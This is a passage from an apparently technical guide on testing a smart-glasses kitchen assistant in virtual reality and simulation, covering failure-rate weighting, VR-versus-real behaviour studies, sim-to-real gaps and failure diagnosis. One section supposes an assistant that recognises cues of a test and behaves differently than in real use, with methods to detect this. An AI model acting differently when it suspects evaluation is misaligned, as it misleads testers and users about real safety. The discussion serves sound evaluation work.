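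The weights must come from outside the testbed, because the tester chose how often each scenario appears inside it. Recordings of everyday wear or logs from an earlier product could supply approximate weights. Kaur shows that without such information, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in the field, because the assistant might fail in a situation that is rare in the test but common at home.

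The weights can also change after release. Wohlin notes in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that usage shifts when developers add services or users change their behaviour. If the failure rate within each type of scenario has stayed the same, the tester can apply new weights to the old results. For example, if emergencies rose from 1 to 5 per cent of uses and ordinary use fell to 86 per cent, the kitchen assistant's overall failure rate would rise from 4 to about 5.5 per cent.

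A tester needs none of this arithmetic to show that a failure can happen. Lewis and Sauro, in *How Many People Do You Need to See Trip on Your Carpet*, describe a host who sees a guest trip on the edge of a carpet and, instead of fixing it straight away, waits to see what happens to the next four. A tester who sees the assistant tell a cook to throw water on burning fat doesn't need to wait for more failures before reporting it, provided that the scenario was fair and the log is complete. But to claim with 95 per cent confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one session in 100, the tester would need about 300 independent sessions without one, in a mix that matches the field. With any other mix, the tester would need known weights and usually more sessions.

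## Do people behave in VR as they do outside it?

A failure rate weighted for field use is still measured on people in headsets. If a cook ignores a virtual alarm that she would obey at home, the rate will be wrong. Several teams have checked for this problem by running the same study in virtual reality and in a real place.

### The same ranking or the same numbers

A VR study has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as the real setting, such as the same share of people leaving by the front door. It has relative validity if the numbers differ but the direction or ranking is the same, for example if people respond faster to spoken warnings than to written ones in both settings.

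In *Comparison of pedestrian wayfinding behavior*, Van Beek, Duives and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern of behaviour in VR and in a real building, but the percentages differed. They sent 34 people to find rooms in a university building in Delft and compared them with 36 people who had done the same tasks in a virtual copy. On two tasks, the room was on a different floor and further along the building. Most people in both groups changed floors before walking along the corridors. In the real building, 97 and 94 per cent did so, compared with 75 and 72 per cent in the headset.

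Some of this gap may have causes other than VR. The virtual copy lacked a staircase that was near the start of one task in the real building, which could explain part of the difference on that task but not on the other. More than half of the people in the real building also said they knew it well, and the researchers had no such figure for the headset group.

An average can also match by chance, when differences on individual tasks partly offset each other. The three tasks took 489 seconds in total in the building and 502 in the headset, which is not a significant difference. But headset users were slower on the first task (161 seconds against 147) and faster on the third (140 against 150).

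The kind of validity a developer needs depends on the decision.

| Question about the invented kitchen assistant | What has to carry over from VR |
|---|---|
| Can a cook misunderstand this warning at all? | Only that the mistake is possible |
| Do cooks return to the pan sooner after a spoken warning or a written one? | The ranking |
| Did an update make cooks ignore more alarms? | The direction of the change |
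| Is 20 seconds long enough to cancel a false alarm? | The number |
| How many false calls will reach the fire brigade? | The number |

Most design choices need only relative validity. Time limits and published failure rates need absolute validity, which is much harder to establish.

### Two studies with opposite results

Voit, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Online, VR, AR, Lab, and In-Situ*, asked five groups of 12 people to rate four household objects that displayed information with coloured lights. A saucer showed whether coffee was cool enough to drink, a stand showed how full the salt and pepper mills were, a plant pot showed when to water the plant, and a speaker showed whether the music was too loud. A hidden researcher controlled the lights. One group watched videos online, one used virtual objects in a headset, and one handled real objects while augmented-reality glasses added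 the lights. The other two groups used physical prototypes, one in a laboratory and the other at home.

The method affected five of the six questionnaire scores, including how attractive and how practical people found the objects, but not the score on the System Usability Scale, a widely used questionnaire. For three scores, the effect of the method also depended on the object. This threatens relative validity, because one object could score best in VR and another at home. Voit and colleagues write that changing the method "can invert the results", but their follow-up tests did not identify any combination of object and method that differed, so they did not demonstrate a reversed ranking.

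The headset ratings were closer to the home ratings than the laboratory ratings were, even though the virtual scene was a copy of the laboratory. Voit and colleagues say they cannot explain this. There was no significant difference between the headset and home ratings, but with 12 people in each group, that is only weak evidence that the two methods agree.

In *Revisited* (2020), Weiß, Angerbauer and colleagues kept the five methods, the questionnaires and the number of participants, but changed the tasks. People put together a chair, drilled a hole, sawed wood and drove in a screw, following projected or virtual graphics. This time the method had no significant effect on any of the six scores. Since a small study can easily miss an effect, the researchers also calculated how likely the data were with and without one. Depending on the score, the data were 3.9 to 11.2 times as likely if the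 method made no difference as if it did.

Weiß and colleagues think the results conflict mainly because the tasks and technology differed. People had to follow the guidance to drill in the right place, so their ratings probably depended mostly on whether it helped. People can ignore a glowing saucer, so their opinions of it may depend more on the room, the novelty and the headset. If this is right, VR ratings of an assistant's step-by-step directions should carry over to use outside VR better than ratings of a background light or chime.

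The home visits also differed. Voit's participants used their own coffee machines and watering cans, whereas Weiß and colleagues brought the wood and power tools. That made their home sessions more like their laboratory sessions, which may have reduced the difference they were looking for. Even if the method mattered equally in both studies, the results could also differ by chance, because a few enthusiastic people can shift the average of a group of 12.

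Both studies compared opinions, so a developer can't use them to predict whether a cook would act on a warning. Weiß and colleagues did not compare how accurately people drilled, and the online groups only watched videos. Participants in both studies also mixed their opinions of the product with those of the equipment. In the second study, a quarter of the answers to open questions (137 of 553) were about the technology, although the questions were only about the guidance. Testers should therefore ask about the headset separately, so that complaints about its weight don't affect the assistant's score.

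### What people looked at and when they left

Mäkelä, Radiah and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Field Studies*, compared what people did in a university lobby and in a virtual copy of it. Both contained a large public screen. Forty people walked past the screen to find a note behind a pillar, half in the real lobby and half in a headset. For half of each group, three actors, or three virtual characters in the headset, stood watching the screen. Earlier research had shown that onlookers draw other people's attention to a screen (the honeypot effect).

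| | Real lobby | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Average time looking at the screen, no onlookers | 1.23 seconds | 4.61 seconds |
| Average time looking at the screen, three onlookers | 1.46 seconds | 10.61 seconds |
| Could say what was on the screen, no onlookers | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Could say what was on the screen, three onlookers | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Both measures rose with onlookers in both settings, but headset users looked at the screen for much longer and took in less of it. Mäkelä and colleagues suggest that the headset's low resolution made the screen hard to read, and that moving with a controller was slower than walking, which gave people more time to look. The paper gives the increase in the headset as 230 per cent, but 10.61 seconds is 2.3 times 4.61 seconds, an increase of 130 per cent.

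The evidence from the real lobby is weak. The onlookers added only 0.23 seconds there, far less than the variation between people (a standard deviation of about 1.7 seconds). The experiment is better evidence that onlookers attract attention in VR than that they attract as much of it as they would in a real lobby.

In a second experiment, 16 people visited both settings. They took a two-minute quiz on a tablet and then had to wait about five minutes for the experimenter. A nearby screen showed a game they could play by moving their arms. Twelve people noticed the screen in the headset and ten in the lobby. In each setting, eight walked up to it or past it. Seven played the game in the headset and four in the lobby. Mäkelä and colleagues judged that 13 of the 16 behaved similarly in both. But anyone who discovered the game in the first session knew about it in the second, which may have made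 the two settings look more alike than they are.

Some differences came from what was missing in VR. Four people in the lobby passed the time on their phones. One headset user took out his phone as well, then realised he couldn't see it. In the invented kitchen, a cook without a phone may watch the pan more closely than she would at home, and the test would then underestimate how often she needs a warning.

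*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* describes an experiment closer to an emergency. A fire alarm went off while each of 150 people was comparing pictures, either in a real room or in a virtual copy of it. Some were alone, some stood next to a person who left, and some stood next to a person who ignored the alarm. In VR, the other person was a computer-generated character.

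| Other person | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Walks out | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Nobody there | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Ignores the alarm | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

In both the real and the virtual room, people were most likely to leave if they saw someone walk out and least likely if they saw someone ignore the alarm, but fewer people left the virtual room overall (30 of 75, against 43 of 75). Compared with when people were alone, six more left in each setting when they saw someone walk out. When they saw someone ignore the alarm, 14 fewer left the real room and only three fewer left the virtual one. The virtual number could not have fallen by 14, because only nine people left when they were alone, but the passive bystander also had less influence in VR in the paper's statistical analysis, which compares odds instead of head counts. A developer who tested the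 kitchen alarm with a virtual relative calmly reading at the table would probably learn that the relative makes the cook less likely to react, but underestimate by how much.

### Why people act differently in a headset

The most obvious reason people behave differently in VR is that they are not in real danger. In the fire-alarm experiment, 68 per cent of people in the virtual room thought the alarm was part of the study, compared with 20 per cent in the real room. People in the virtual room also felt less at risk. Van Beek and colleagues cite a study by Ewart and Johnson in which people chose similar routes in a real and a virtual building, but headset users were more likely to do implausible things such as jump off a balcony.

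But novelty can make people more attentive. Seven of the 16 people in Mäkelä's second experiment said they were more interested in exploring the virtual lobby than the real one. Someone who has never used a headset may pay close attention to everything in the virtual kitchen, including messages she would soon learn to ignore.

A single short session cannot show when that would happen. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, a 2025 review by Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, reports that the vast majority of VR studies look at people only once. It adds that in studies that follow people for longer, time often explains as much of the variation in results as the factor being tested. Bailenson and colleagues describe the review as their own perspective, discussed informally with 11 other specialists, and not as a systematic analysis.

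People also see and feel things differently in VR. Bailenson and colleagues count people's tendency to underestimate distances among the most reliable findings in VR research. It occurs with both old and modern headsets and gets worse for objects further away. Possible causes include the narrow field of view, the weight of the headset and imperfect depth cues. How close a cook's sleeve gets to a virtual burner is therefore poor evidence of how close it would get to a real one, especially since she can't feel any heat in VR.

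Headset users may also look around less. In the Delft experiment, people's heads turned at an average of about 22 degrees per second in the real building and about 9 in the headset. Van Beek and colleagues suspect that the controls caused this, because participants moved in whatever direction they faced and would have gone off course if they had looked around. They add that the virtual copy contained fewer posters and sculptures. If an assistant uses a camera on the wearer's head, the picture would be steadier in the test than in the field, and might also show less of the room.

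The display can affect how hard a task feels. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026) had people operate a robot remotely using a single headset that could mix real and virtual surroundings to different degrees. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when they could see their real surroundings with graphics added than in full VR. The study did not test whether VR results carry over to real settings, but it suggests that a workload score from a virtual kitchen partly reflects the VR itself.

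Participants also know that somebody is watching. Five people in Mäkelä's second experiment said the recording made them reluctant to do anything in VR that they thought was outside the study. Nobody said this about the real lobby, although the researchers recorded people there too. Mäkelä and colleagues suggest that being watched feels different when you can't see who is watching. Three people were also afraid of bumping into something, and five were unsure what the controllers might do. The researchers recommend giving people an ordinary reason to be in the virtual place and a chance to do the thing under study without pushing them into it. In the kitchen, for example, a telephone ringing in the next room would give people a reason to leave the pan without instructing them to.

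The volunteers may be unusual. In *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses*, Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026) searched for studies published between 2015 and April 2025 that used virtual, augmented or mixed reality to investigate social robots, and found only 33 that met their criteria. The participants were mostly young, male and Western. Bailenson and colleagues point out that headsets fit some heads better than others, and that not everyone can stand for half an hour, use both hands or see in stereo. The tests may therefore exclude some of the people who could benefit most from a kitchen assistant.

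The robot studies also provide little evidence about how people deal with an assistant that responds to them. Participants did not interact with the robot in 15 of the 33 studies, and 29 took place in laboratories. Helgert and colleagues write that VR is widely acknowledged to have high ecological validity, but they report that researchers in many of the studies they reviewed questioned whether their own results would apply in the real world.

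A cook may be less responsive to an alarm in VR because she is in no real danger, but she may also be more responsive because VR is new to her and she doesn't have her phone. A tester therefore can't correct for these influences with a single adjustment.

### Headsets compared with screens

Few developers can test an assistant in a real kitchen fire, so they are more likely to be choosing between a headset and a screen. There is some evidence that the headset produces results closer to those from real settings. In the study by Voit and colleagues, ratings from people who watched videos online differed significantly from the home ratings on three of the six scores, while the headset ratings differed on none. People in the headset group also answered 87.5 per cent of the open questions, compared with 50 per cent in the online group. However, the online group had no researcher in the room, so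 the headset may not explain the difference in response rates.

Headsets can also make people afraid. Bailenson and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which people walk along a plank over a virtual drop. Participants showed real fear of the height, even with equipment that would now count as crude. Bailenson and colleagues also cite a study in which people treated in VR for a fear of flying had not relapsed three years later. These findings show that VR can produce real emotions and that some effects last outside it, but not that the same share of people would step back from a real edge as from a virtual one.

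Research on evacuation robots supports the same conclusion. A screen study gave a misleading picture of how people respond to a robot that has failed, while a later headset study closely reproduced a physical evacuation. A screen study can still get the main result right. In a study by Kobes and colleagues, described in the fire-alarm paper, most people went to the nearest exit both in a real hotel and in a copy of it on a computer monitor. But exit signs influenced people more in the real hotel and smoke influenced them more on the screen, so a designer relying on the screen would have misjudged which cues matter. The conditions were not well matched, because some of the real evacuations took place unannounced at night while guests were asleep.

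A headset may add little when researchers are collecting opinions. Weiß and colleagues found no significant difference in questionnaire scores between videos and the other methods, and the raters of self-driving cars described earlier gave similar safety scores with and without a headset. A screen is probably good enough for asking whether an instruction is clear. A headset is more useful when the result depends on where people look, how they move or whether they are frightened. To measure this advantage properly, researchers would have to stage the same scene on a screen, in a headset and in a real room, and record what people do. Voit and Weiß came close to this design, but they recorded ratings rather than behavior.

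### What a presence score can show

Testers often measure presence with a questionnaire. The fire-alarm experiment gives little support for treating a high score as proof that people behaved naturally. People who were alone in the virtual room rated their general sense of being there at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, but only 9 of the 25 left when the alarm sounded, compared with 17 of 25 in the real room.

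Presence scores also did not predict which results VR would reproduce. General presence did not differ significantly between the three virtual groups, but VR reproduced the influence of the person who walked out much better than that of the person who stayed. Ratings of the alarm were just as uninformative, since about nine in ten people in each room called it realistic or very realistic, but most of those in VR still thought it was staged. The paper does not report whether people with higher presence scores were more likely to leave.

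Immersion is a related measure. In the study by Voit and colleagues, people wearing augmented-reality glasses stood in a real room and handled real objects, but reported less immersion than people who saw only virtual ones. Voit and colleagues think the weight and narrow view of the glasses lowered the ratings. If so, the score partly measured how comfortable the equipment was. A developer who chose the method with the highest immersion score would have rejected one that used more of the real world.

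A low presence score is more informative. If a cook says she never felt she was in a kitchen, testers can learn little about the assistant from her failure to react to the alarm. Bailenson and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour as well as using questionnaires, and testers can do this both in VR and in a real kitchen for the harmless parts of a scenario. For example, they can set off a false alarm while a steak sears in a real kitchen, and record how many cooks cancel it and how quickly. If two versions of the alarm rank the same way in the real kitchen as in VR, testers have some reason to trust the ranking from a virtual fire, though fear could still change it in a real one.

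## Does the assistant behave in simulation as it does outside it?

Even if a cook behaves in a headset just as she does at home, the test can mislead, because the assistant receives rendered images and clean sound instead of what real glasses would pick up. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways such differences make test results wrong. A simulator that is less demanding than the real world hides failures that the real system has, which gives developers false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen outside it, which leads engineers to fix problems that don't exist. One testbed can do both, and testers can only find out how often by repeating some of its scenarios outside it.

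### What a real camera and microphone add

Rendered images are sharp and arrive on time unless someone adds faults, but images from the glasses are worse. The picture blurs when the cook turns her head, sunlight glares off the steel pan, her arm hides the burner, and post covers half the worktop. The assistant may then overlook a tea towel that it found easily in the virtual kitchen. It may also fail only in simulation, for example by not recognising smoke that the simulator draws as a flat grey sheet.

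*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these faults in its renderings. It tests 26 vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, on scenes of solar-panel installation and car repair. The pictures imitate those taken with a phone. In 70 per cent of them the camera is steady and focused on the target, in 15 per cent it is focused elsewhere, and in 15 per cent the hand holding it shakes. Software then adds sensor noise, lens faults and compression.

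The models averaged 0.71 out of 1 on questions about what the pictures showed when the view met the requirements for a usable photo, and 0.50 when it did not. The drop was largest for reading text. The models were also less reliable at judging whether a bolt was present when something hid part of its mounting. Someone photographing finished work aims the camera, but a cook wearing camera glasses looks wherever she needs to, so her glasses will probably record many more poor views.

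Smart glasses also discard much of what the camera records. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The camera supplies 24 frames per second, but the software sends on only about one, compressed to 50 per cent quality, to save bandwidth and money. It would miss a half-second flare-up in the pan about half the time. Wearers can also switch to sound alone to save the battery or cope with an unstable connection, and the assistant then receives no video. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* crops and shrinks the video before sending it. A testbed has to imitate these losses as well as the camera's field of view.

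Sound causes similar problems. The glasses in *Egocentric Co-Pilot* use loudness to detect when somebody is speaking. That should work well in a quiet virtual kitchen, but in a real one, with the extractor fan on and a child talking over the cook, the software might start listening too early or treat the child's words as part of the cook's request.

Some faults don't appear in short sessions, however good the rendering is. *From Seeing to Acting* points out that benchmarks for wearable assistants often omit sensor dropouts, varying network conditions and devices that slow down when they overheat. Glasses that work in a ten-minute test may behave differently after an hour beside a hot stove.

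Not every difference between simulation and reality affects the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that a more realistic image may not change a car's behaviour, but a small timing error can change the result if the car is close to the point where it has to brake. Testers should therefore judge a simulator by whether its inaccuracies change results, which they cannot tell from how realistic it looks.

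### Rendered pictures and real photographs

Perrault and colleagues also had real photographs for three of their questions, and they tested 22 of the models on both rendered pictures and real photographs. The models had to read a tape measure (133 readings from 84 photographs), name the side of a car (117 photographs) and judge how badly a panel was damaged (63 photographs). Models that did well on rendered pictures tended to do well on real ones. The rank correlation (1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 and was lowest for damage. The tape measure was the hardest task and the side of the car the easiest with both kinds of picture.

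However, the simulated and real scenes match only loosely. The rendered tape measured the gap under a solar panel, while the real one measured everyday objects such as tables and monitors. The models ranged from small ones that can run on a personal device to the most expensive on the market, so much of the correlation may come from strong models beating weak ones at everything. A developer choosing between two strong models therefore has less reason to trust their order. Even if the ranking is the same in both settings, a developer can't use it to work out how often a model will fail on real pictures.

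The comparison helps show whether poor results on rendered scenes are due only to the rendering. On rendered pictures, the models read the tape to within an eighth of an inch only 11 per cent of the time on average, and the best two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, managed 36 per cent. Tape reading was also the hardest task on real photographs, so the simulator is probably not the main cause of the poor results.

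A kitchen assistant would need to notice a towel touching a burner. The closest question in *RealityBench* was whether a wire touched the roof. The average score on that question was 0.57 and the best was 0.74, but Perrault and colleagues had no real photographs for it.

### When teams re-ran simulated tests physically

Photographs cannot show what happens after a system acts, so several teams have repeated simulated tests with physical machines. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a test track in California and a digital copy of it. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They simulated 1,294 versions, and the car came too close to the pedestrian in 2 per cent of them. They then chose seven versions, two that had failed in simulation and five that had passed, and ran them 23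 times on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

The car came too close in five of the eight runs of versions that had failed in simulation, and hit the dummy in one of them. It also came too close in one of the 15 runs of versions that had passed, in a version whose timings were close to those of the simulated failures. Results varied a lot even when the instructions stayed the same. In one version, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. Possible reasons for the mismatch with simulation include GPS errors at the start, an operator who triggered the dummy by hand, sparser laser-scanner data in the simulator, and driving software that ran on a different computer.

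In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five robot control programs on the same 45 arrangements of household objects, once in simulation and once with a cheap physical arm. The programs kept their ranking, but each succeeded 9 to 31 percentage points less often with the physical arm. One program put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine physical ones. Hickok largely blames the physical bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place.

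In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), researchers looked for changes to a camera image that would make a small rover leave its track. They tried each of 60 changes twice in simulation and compared the outcomes with those of a physical rover. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes similar tests with a one-sixteenth-scale car and distortions such as blur and fog. The result was equally severe in simulation and in the physical car in 58 per cent of 285 configurations, worse in the physical car in 27 per cent and worse in simulation in 15 per cent.

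| Study | Machine | Simulated failures that reappeared | Simulated passes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Self-driving car | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Hickok | Robot arm | 89 of 99 (90%) | 57 of 126 (45%) |
| *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* | Rover | 58 of 61 (95%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| *Mind the Gap!* | Model car | Not given | 25 of 86 (29%) |

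The counts are not strictly comparable, because the first row counts runs on the track and the third counts runs of the simulator. The share of failures that reappeared also depends on how often the physical machine fails anyway. The physical arm failed 65 per cent of its attempts, so about 65 per cent of the simulated failures would have reappeared even if they had been picked at random. For the rover, the figure is 72 per cent, partly because its physical track had tighter bends than the simulated one. Both simulators did better than chance, with 90 and 95 per cent of failures reappearing, but the margin is smaller than those percentages alone suggest.

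Simulated passes were less reliable than simulated failures. Nearly half of the simulated passes became failures in physical tests with the arm and the rover. The share was much lower on the test track, but Fremont and colleagues had deliberately chosen two of their five passing versions because they looked clearly safe. A developer should usually investigate a simulated failure, and should not treat a simulated pass as proof of safety.

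None of these machines was advising a person. An assistant on smart glasses does not grip or steer, so a bin of the wrong weight would hardly affect it, but a late or blurred picture would. The percentages are a good reason to check a virtual kitchen against a real one, but a tester can't use them to predict how many failures the virtual kitchen will miss.

The direction of the error can also depend on the type of fault. In *Mind the Gap!*, images designed to fool the model car's driving software had a milder effect on the physical car than on the simulated one in 16 of 36 configurations, and never a worse one. Camera noise may have weakened the attack. But the researchers had trained separate copies of the software for the two cars, so some of the differences may come from the training.

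Developers have few figures of this kind. Of the 235 studies of driving simulation that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only eight reported how often the system passed, failed or had to hand back control. They recommend publishing the full table of paired outcomes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers robot programs written by AI coding agents, also notes that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also work on the robot. In one system it describes, eight of ten tasks solved in simulation also succeeded on the robot.

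### Failures that the simulator causes

A simulator may miscalculate what happens when two objects touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a detector that looks for such errors in robot tests. In one check, the detector flagged 40 failed attempts as suspicious, and 34 of them succeeded when the researchers replayed the robot's recorded actions in a repaired physics engine. A tester who had accepted those 34 failures would have blamed the robot for the simulator's errors. Because the detector had picked out these 40 attempts, the result doesn't show that most simulated failures are false.

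The same thing could happen in the invented kitchen if the virtual towel sank almost out of sight into the worktop while the scene graph still listed it. Watching the assistant's own video of each failure would reveal this.

Practitioners seem to trust simulated failures more than simulated passes. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers tried a tool that searches for difficult obstacle courses. They said the failures it found matched those they had seen on real robots, but one would "still retest" in the real world. The engineers were giving opinions, not rerunning the tests, but their comments fit the pattern in the table.

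### If the assistant recognises the test

A language model may recognise that somebody is testing it and act differently. Applying this concern to a virtual kitchen is an inference, but such a kitchen offers plenty of clues, such as a spotless worktop, light that never changes and a fire that breaks out five minutes after the session begins. An assistant that took these as signs of a test might warn more readily than it would in a real home, and the tester would then underestimate how often it would miss a real fire. It might also decide not to call the fire brigade because it concluded that nothing could burn.

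Different behaviour on rendered and filmed scenes doesn't by itself show that this has happened, since the assistant may recognise what is in one of them less accurately. Testers can separate the two explanations by asking the assistant, in a fresh run, to describe the same images without deciding what to do. If it describes the rendered and filmed pans alike but calls for help in only one case, misreading the images is an unlikely explanation.

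Perrault and colleagues used a similar method to find out whether models rejected photographs because they misread the scene or because they misapplied the requirement. In the three types of scene where the researchers could check, models rejected at least 89 per cent of the pictures in which they reported a defect, so they applied the requirement fairly consistently. Most of the models' wrong rejections came with a misreading, such as calling an upright tape measure tilted.

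A model might also invent a defect to justify a verdict it has already given. To check this, Perrault and colleagues retested nine models, asking for the verdict last or not at all. Seven described the pictures much as before, but the two cheapest reported fewer defects when they were not asked for a verdict. A tester should therefore ask for the description separately, and not after the assistant has decided whether to raise the alarm.

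Removing clues that the session is simulated also helps. The dummy emergency number should look the same to the assistant as the real one, and most sessions should pass without an emergency. Testers with access to the model's written reasoning can search it for remarks about simulations or tests, but a model could react to a clue without mentioning it.

### What no session contains

A headset session lasts perhaps half an hour, whereas people may use a pair of glasses for years. Even field trials cover little of that time. Four of the people who built VisionClaw used it in their daily lives for an average of 13.8 days each and recorded 555 interactions over 25.8 hours, or about 28 minutes per person per day of use. Builders also know what their system does badly and can avoid asking for it.

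About 12 per cent of those interactions involved recalling something, which an assistant can do only if it has a record to search. In a virtual session, it starts with either no personal history or one the tester has written. *From Seeing to Acting* points out that a user can ask again after a wrong answer, but a false memory can cause harm long after the event behind it. Suppose the invented kitchen assistant watches the cook make a well-done steak for her father in March and stores this as her own preference. In June, it tells her to leave her steak on the heat. Separate half-hour sessions would not reveal this misread intent unless the tester carried the assistant's memory over from one to the next.

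The simulation also lacks other people's devices. A guest may wear glasses with a different assistant, and each assistant may treat the other's spoken warnings as requests. A smart speaker may answer a question the cook meant for her glasses. Testers can stage some of these encounters, but they cannot buy every device a guest might bring.

The assistant will also change. The one Liu and colleagues built depends on the glasses, a phone app, a Google model and a separate program that carries out tasks. An update to any of them could alter its behaviour while the product keeps the same name. *From Seeing to Acting* therefore treats any claim about what smart glasses can do as applying only to a particular system version in particular conditions, and test results should be limited in the same way.

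### Checking a sample outside the simulator

The easiest check is to film some of the scenarios through the actual glasses and feed the recordings to the assistant. In the invented kitchen, testers could safely film the searing steak, a steaming kettle and a towel beside an unlit burner. They should send the recordings through the same cropping, compression and network as the product uses, then compare the assistant's responses with its responses to the rendered versions. Recordings are enough to check whether the assistant would have given a warning.

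Changing the rendering is another easy check. *ENACT* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret first-person views, tested GPT-5 mini on images of varying realism. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) replaced a robot simulator's standard textures with ones closer to real objects and backgrounds. The new textures had only a limited effect. The same types of question were still easier, and the same model still performed best.

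A tester could vary the kitchen's textures, lighting, blur and frame rate one at a time. If the assistant raises the alarm only with one style of smoke, the tester should not rely on the result until they have checked it against real footage. If the result stays the same across versions, that is encouraging but not conclusive, since every version may share the same mistake, such as smoke that rises too slowly.

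Some scenarios need to be rebuilt in a physical kitchen with a person wearing the glasses, which is slow. For the self-driving car, about eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for around 25 runs. Testers therefore have to choose which scenarios to rebuild. Re-running only the ones that failed in simulation would miss the more common error in the table.

*Mind the Gap!* selected passes for physical testing by measuring how uncertain the driving software was during each simulated run. The 42 most uncertain of the 86 passes included 21 of the 25 that failed physically, whereas a random 42 would have included about 12. The researchers could check what the method would have missed because they had already run all 86 physically. Language models don't always provide a comparable measure of uncertainty, but a kitchen tester could pick scenes where repeated runs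 gave different answers.

Such a selection is good for finding failures, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample. If testers rebuilt 30 randomly chosen passes and none failed, up to about 10 per cent of the other passes could still fail, by the earlier formula for tests without failures. Pairs of simulated and physical runs can also correct an overall rate, much as human verdicts correct a model judge's verdicts. According to *Physical AI* (2026), combining a few pairs with many simulated trials gives an equally precise estimate of a robot's performance with 20 to 25 per cent fewer physical trials.

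When the two runs disagree, the logs can help show why. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that stalls while opening a drawer. Its simulated copy approaches the drawer in the same way but opens it easily, so the simulated drawer is probably wrong. In the kitchen, the tester can likewise look for the first step where the two logs differ.

All these results apply only to the software version tested. After each update to the model, the app or the glasses, testers should replay the stored recordings and run their regression tests with simulated users. If the update changes the wording or timing of warnings, they also need to test with people in headsets again. A provider may update a model without announcing it, so testers should also replay a small set of recordings on a schedule, even when they know of no change.

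## From a recorded failure to a change in the product

Once testers are satisfied that a failure is real and not a fault of the simulator, the developer has to decide what to change. A repair to the wrong part can make the scenario pass while the fault remains, so it helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Reproduce the failure from the log.
2. Find the earliest step that went wrong: sensing, inference, timing, wording or the user's response.
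3. Grade the harm the failure could do.
4. Choose a remedy.
5. Re-run the scenario and its matched control (the other scene in its matched pair).
6. Keep both scenes as regression tests.
7. Look for the failure in a small supervised field trial.

Suppose the assistant in the invented kitchen calls the fire brigade while the cook sears her steak. The tester replays the saved images and sound to the same version of the assistant 20 times, and it makes the call in 14 of them. At that rate, a single run has about a 30 per cent chance of going well even if a repair did nothing, so one clean run after the repair proves little. Five clean runs in a row would happen by luck only about once in 400 attempts. If the assistant never makes the call in the replays before the repair, they may lack something that caused it, such as a slow connection, and the tester has to repeat the whole session.

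### Finding the earliest wrong step

The same needless call could start at any of the five steps.

| Step | What the log might show | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Glare makes the oil look orange in the camera image | Camera exposure |
| Inference | The image is clear, but the model describes the sear as a fire | The model or its instructions |
| Timing | The cook flamed some brandy, and the call went out after the flame had died | Response time, or a fresh look at the pan before calling |
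| Wording | The assistant asked "Do you want help?" and the cook, thinking of the recipe, said yes | The question |
| User's response | The cook understood the question but touched "yes" by accident | The button |

*From Seeing to Acting* lists the timing fault among its unacceptable failures for smart glasses. In this fault, a high-risk action happens after the evidence for it has become invalid, with no visible sign of trouble. The paper recommends testing for such faults by putting the system under load and cutting parts of the network.

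*Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro, 2025) describes a repair that depended on finding the right step. The team's assistant, SocraBot, ran on GPT-4o and advised people designing an engine bracket on an ordinary computer. The team replayed recordings of 15 earlier sessions, paused at chosen moments and generated the advice SocraBot would have given. One long set of instructions never produced tips about the design software, so the team split it into three.

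Live sessions with five people then exposed a fault the team had missed in the replays. SocraBot often misidentified the stage of the task the person had reached, so its advice was irrelevant. A researcher screened every message before the user saw it and noted why each rejected message was wrong. The messages were satisfactory whenever SocraBot identified the stage correctly, so rewriting them would have achieved little. The team gave the model one prompt to identify the stage and another to write the message, refined the first using the old recordings, and ran live sessions with five new people.

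After the design change, the finished brackets scored 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.6 in the first round and 1.0 for people with no assistant. The software was not solely responsible for this improvement, because the researcher overruled about half of its judgements about the stage in the second round. The sessions are good evidence that advice improves when the stage is identified correctly, but much weaker evidence that the new prompt could identify it unaided.

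### Grading the harm

Medical-device regulation offers a model for grading failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its new guidance at a town hall in July 2026. According to the transcript, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), companies should list every task the user performs and identify the critical ones, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not done. The FDA slides link each hazard to a specific harm, a severity grade, a remedy and the scenario that tests the remedy. Companies should update the list as they discover new hazards.

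A tester should grade the failure in the steak scene by the harm it could cause, even though nothing burned. The call could keep a fire crew from a real fire, and repeated calls could lead the cook to switch off the emergency mode, as people do with smoke alarms. The tester should separately record how often the failure occurs.

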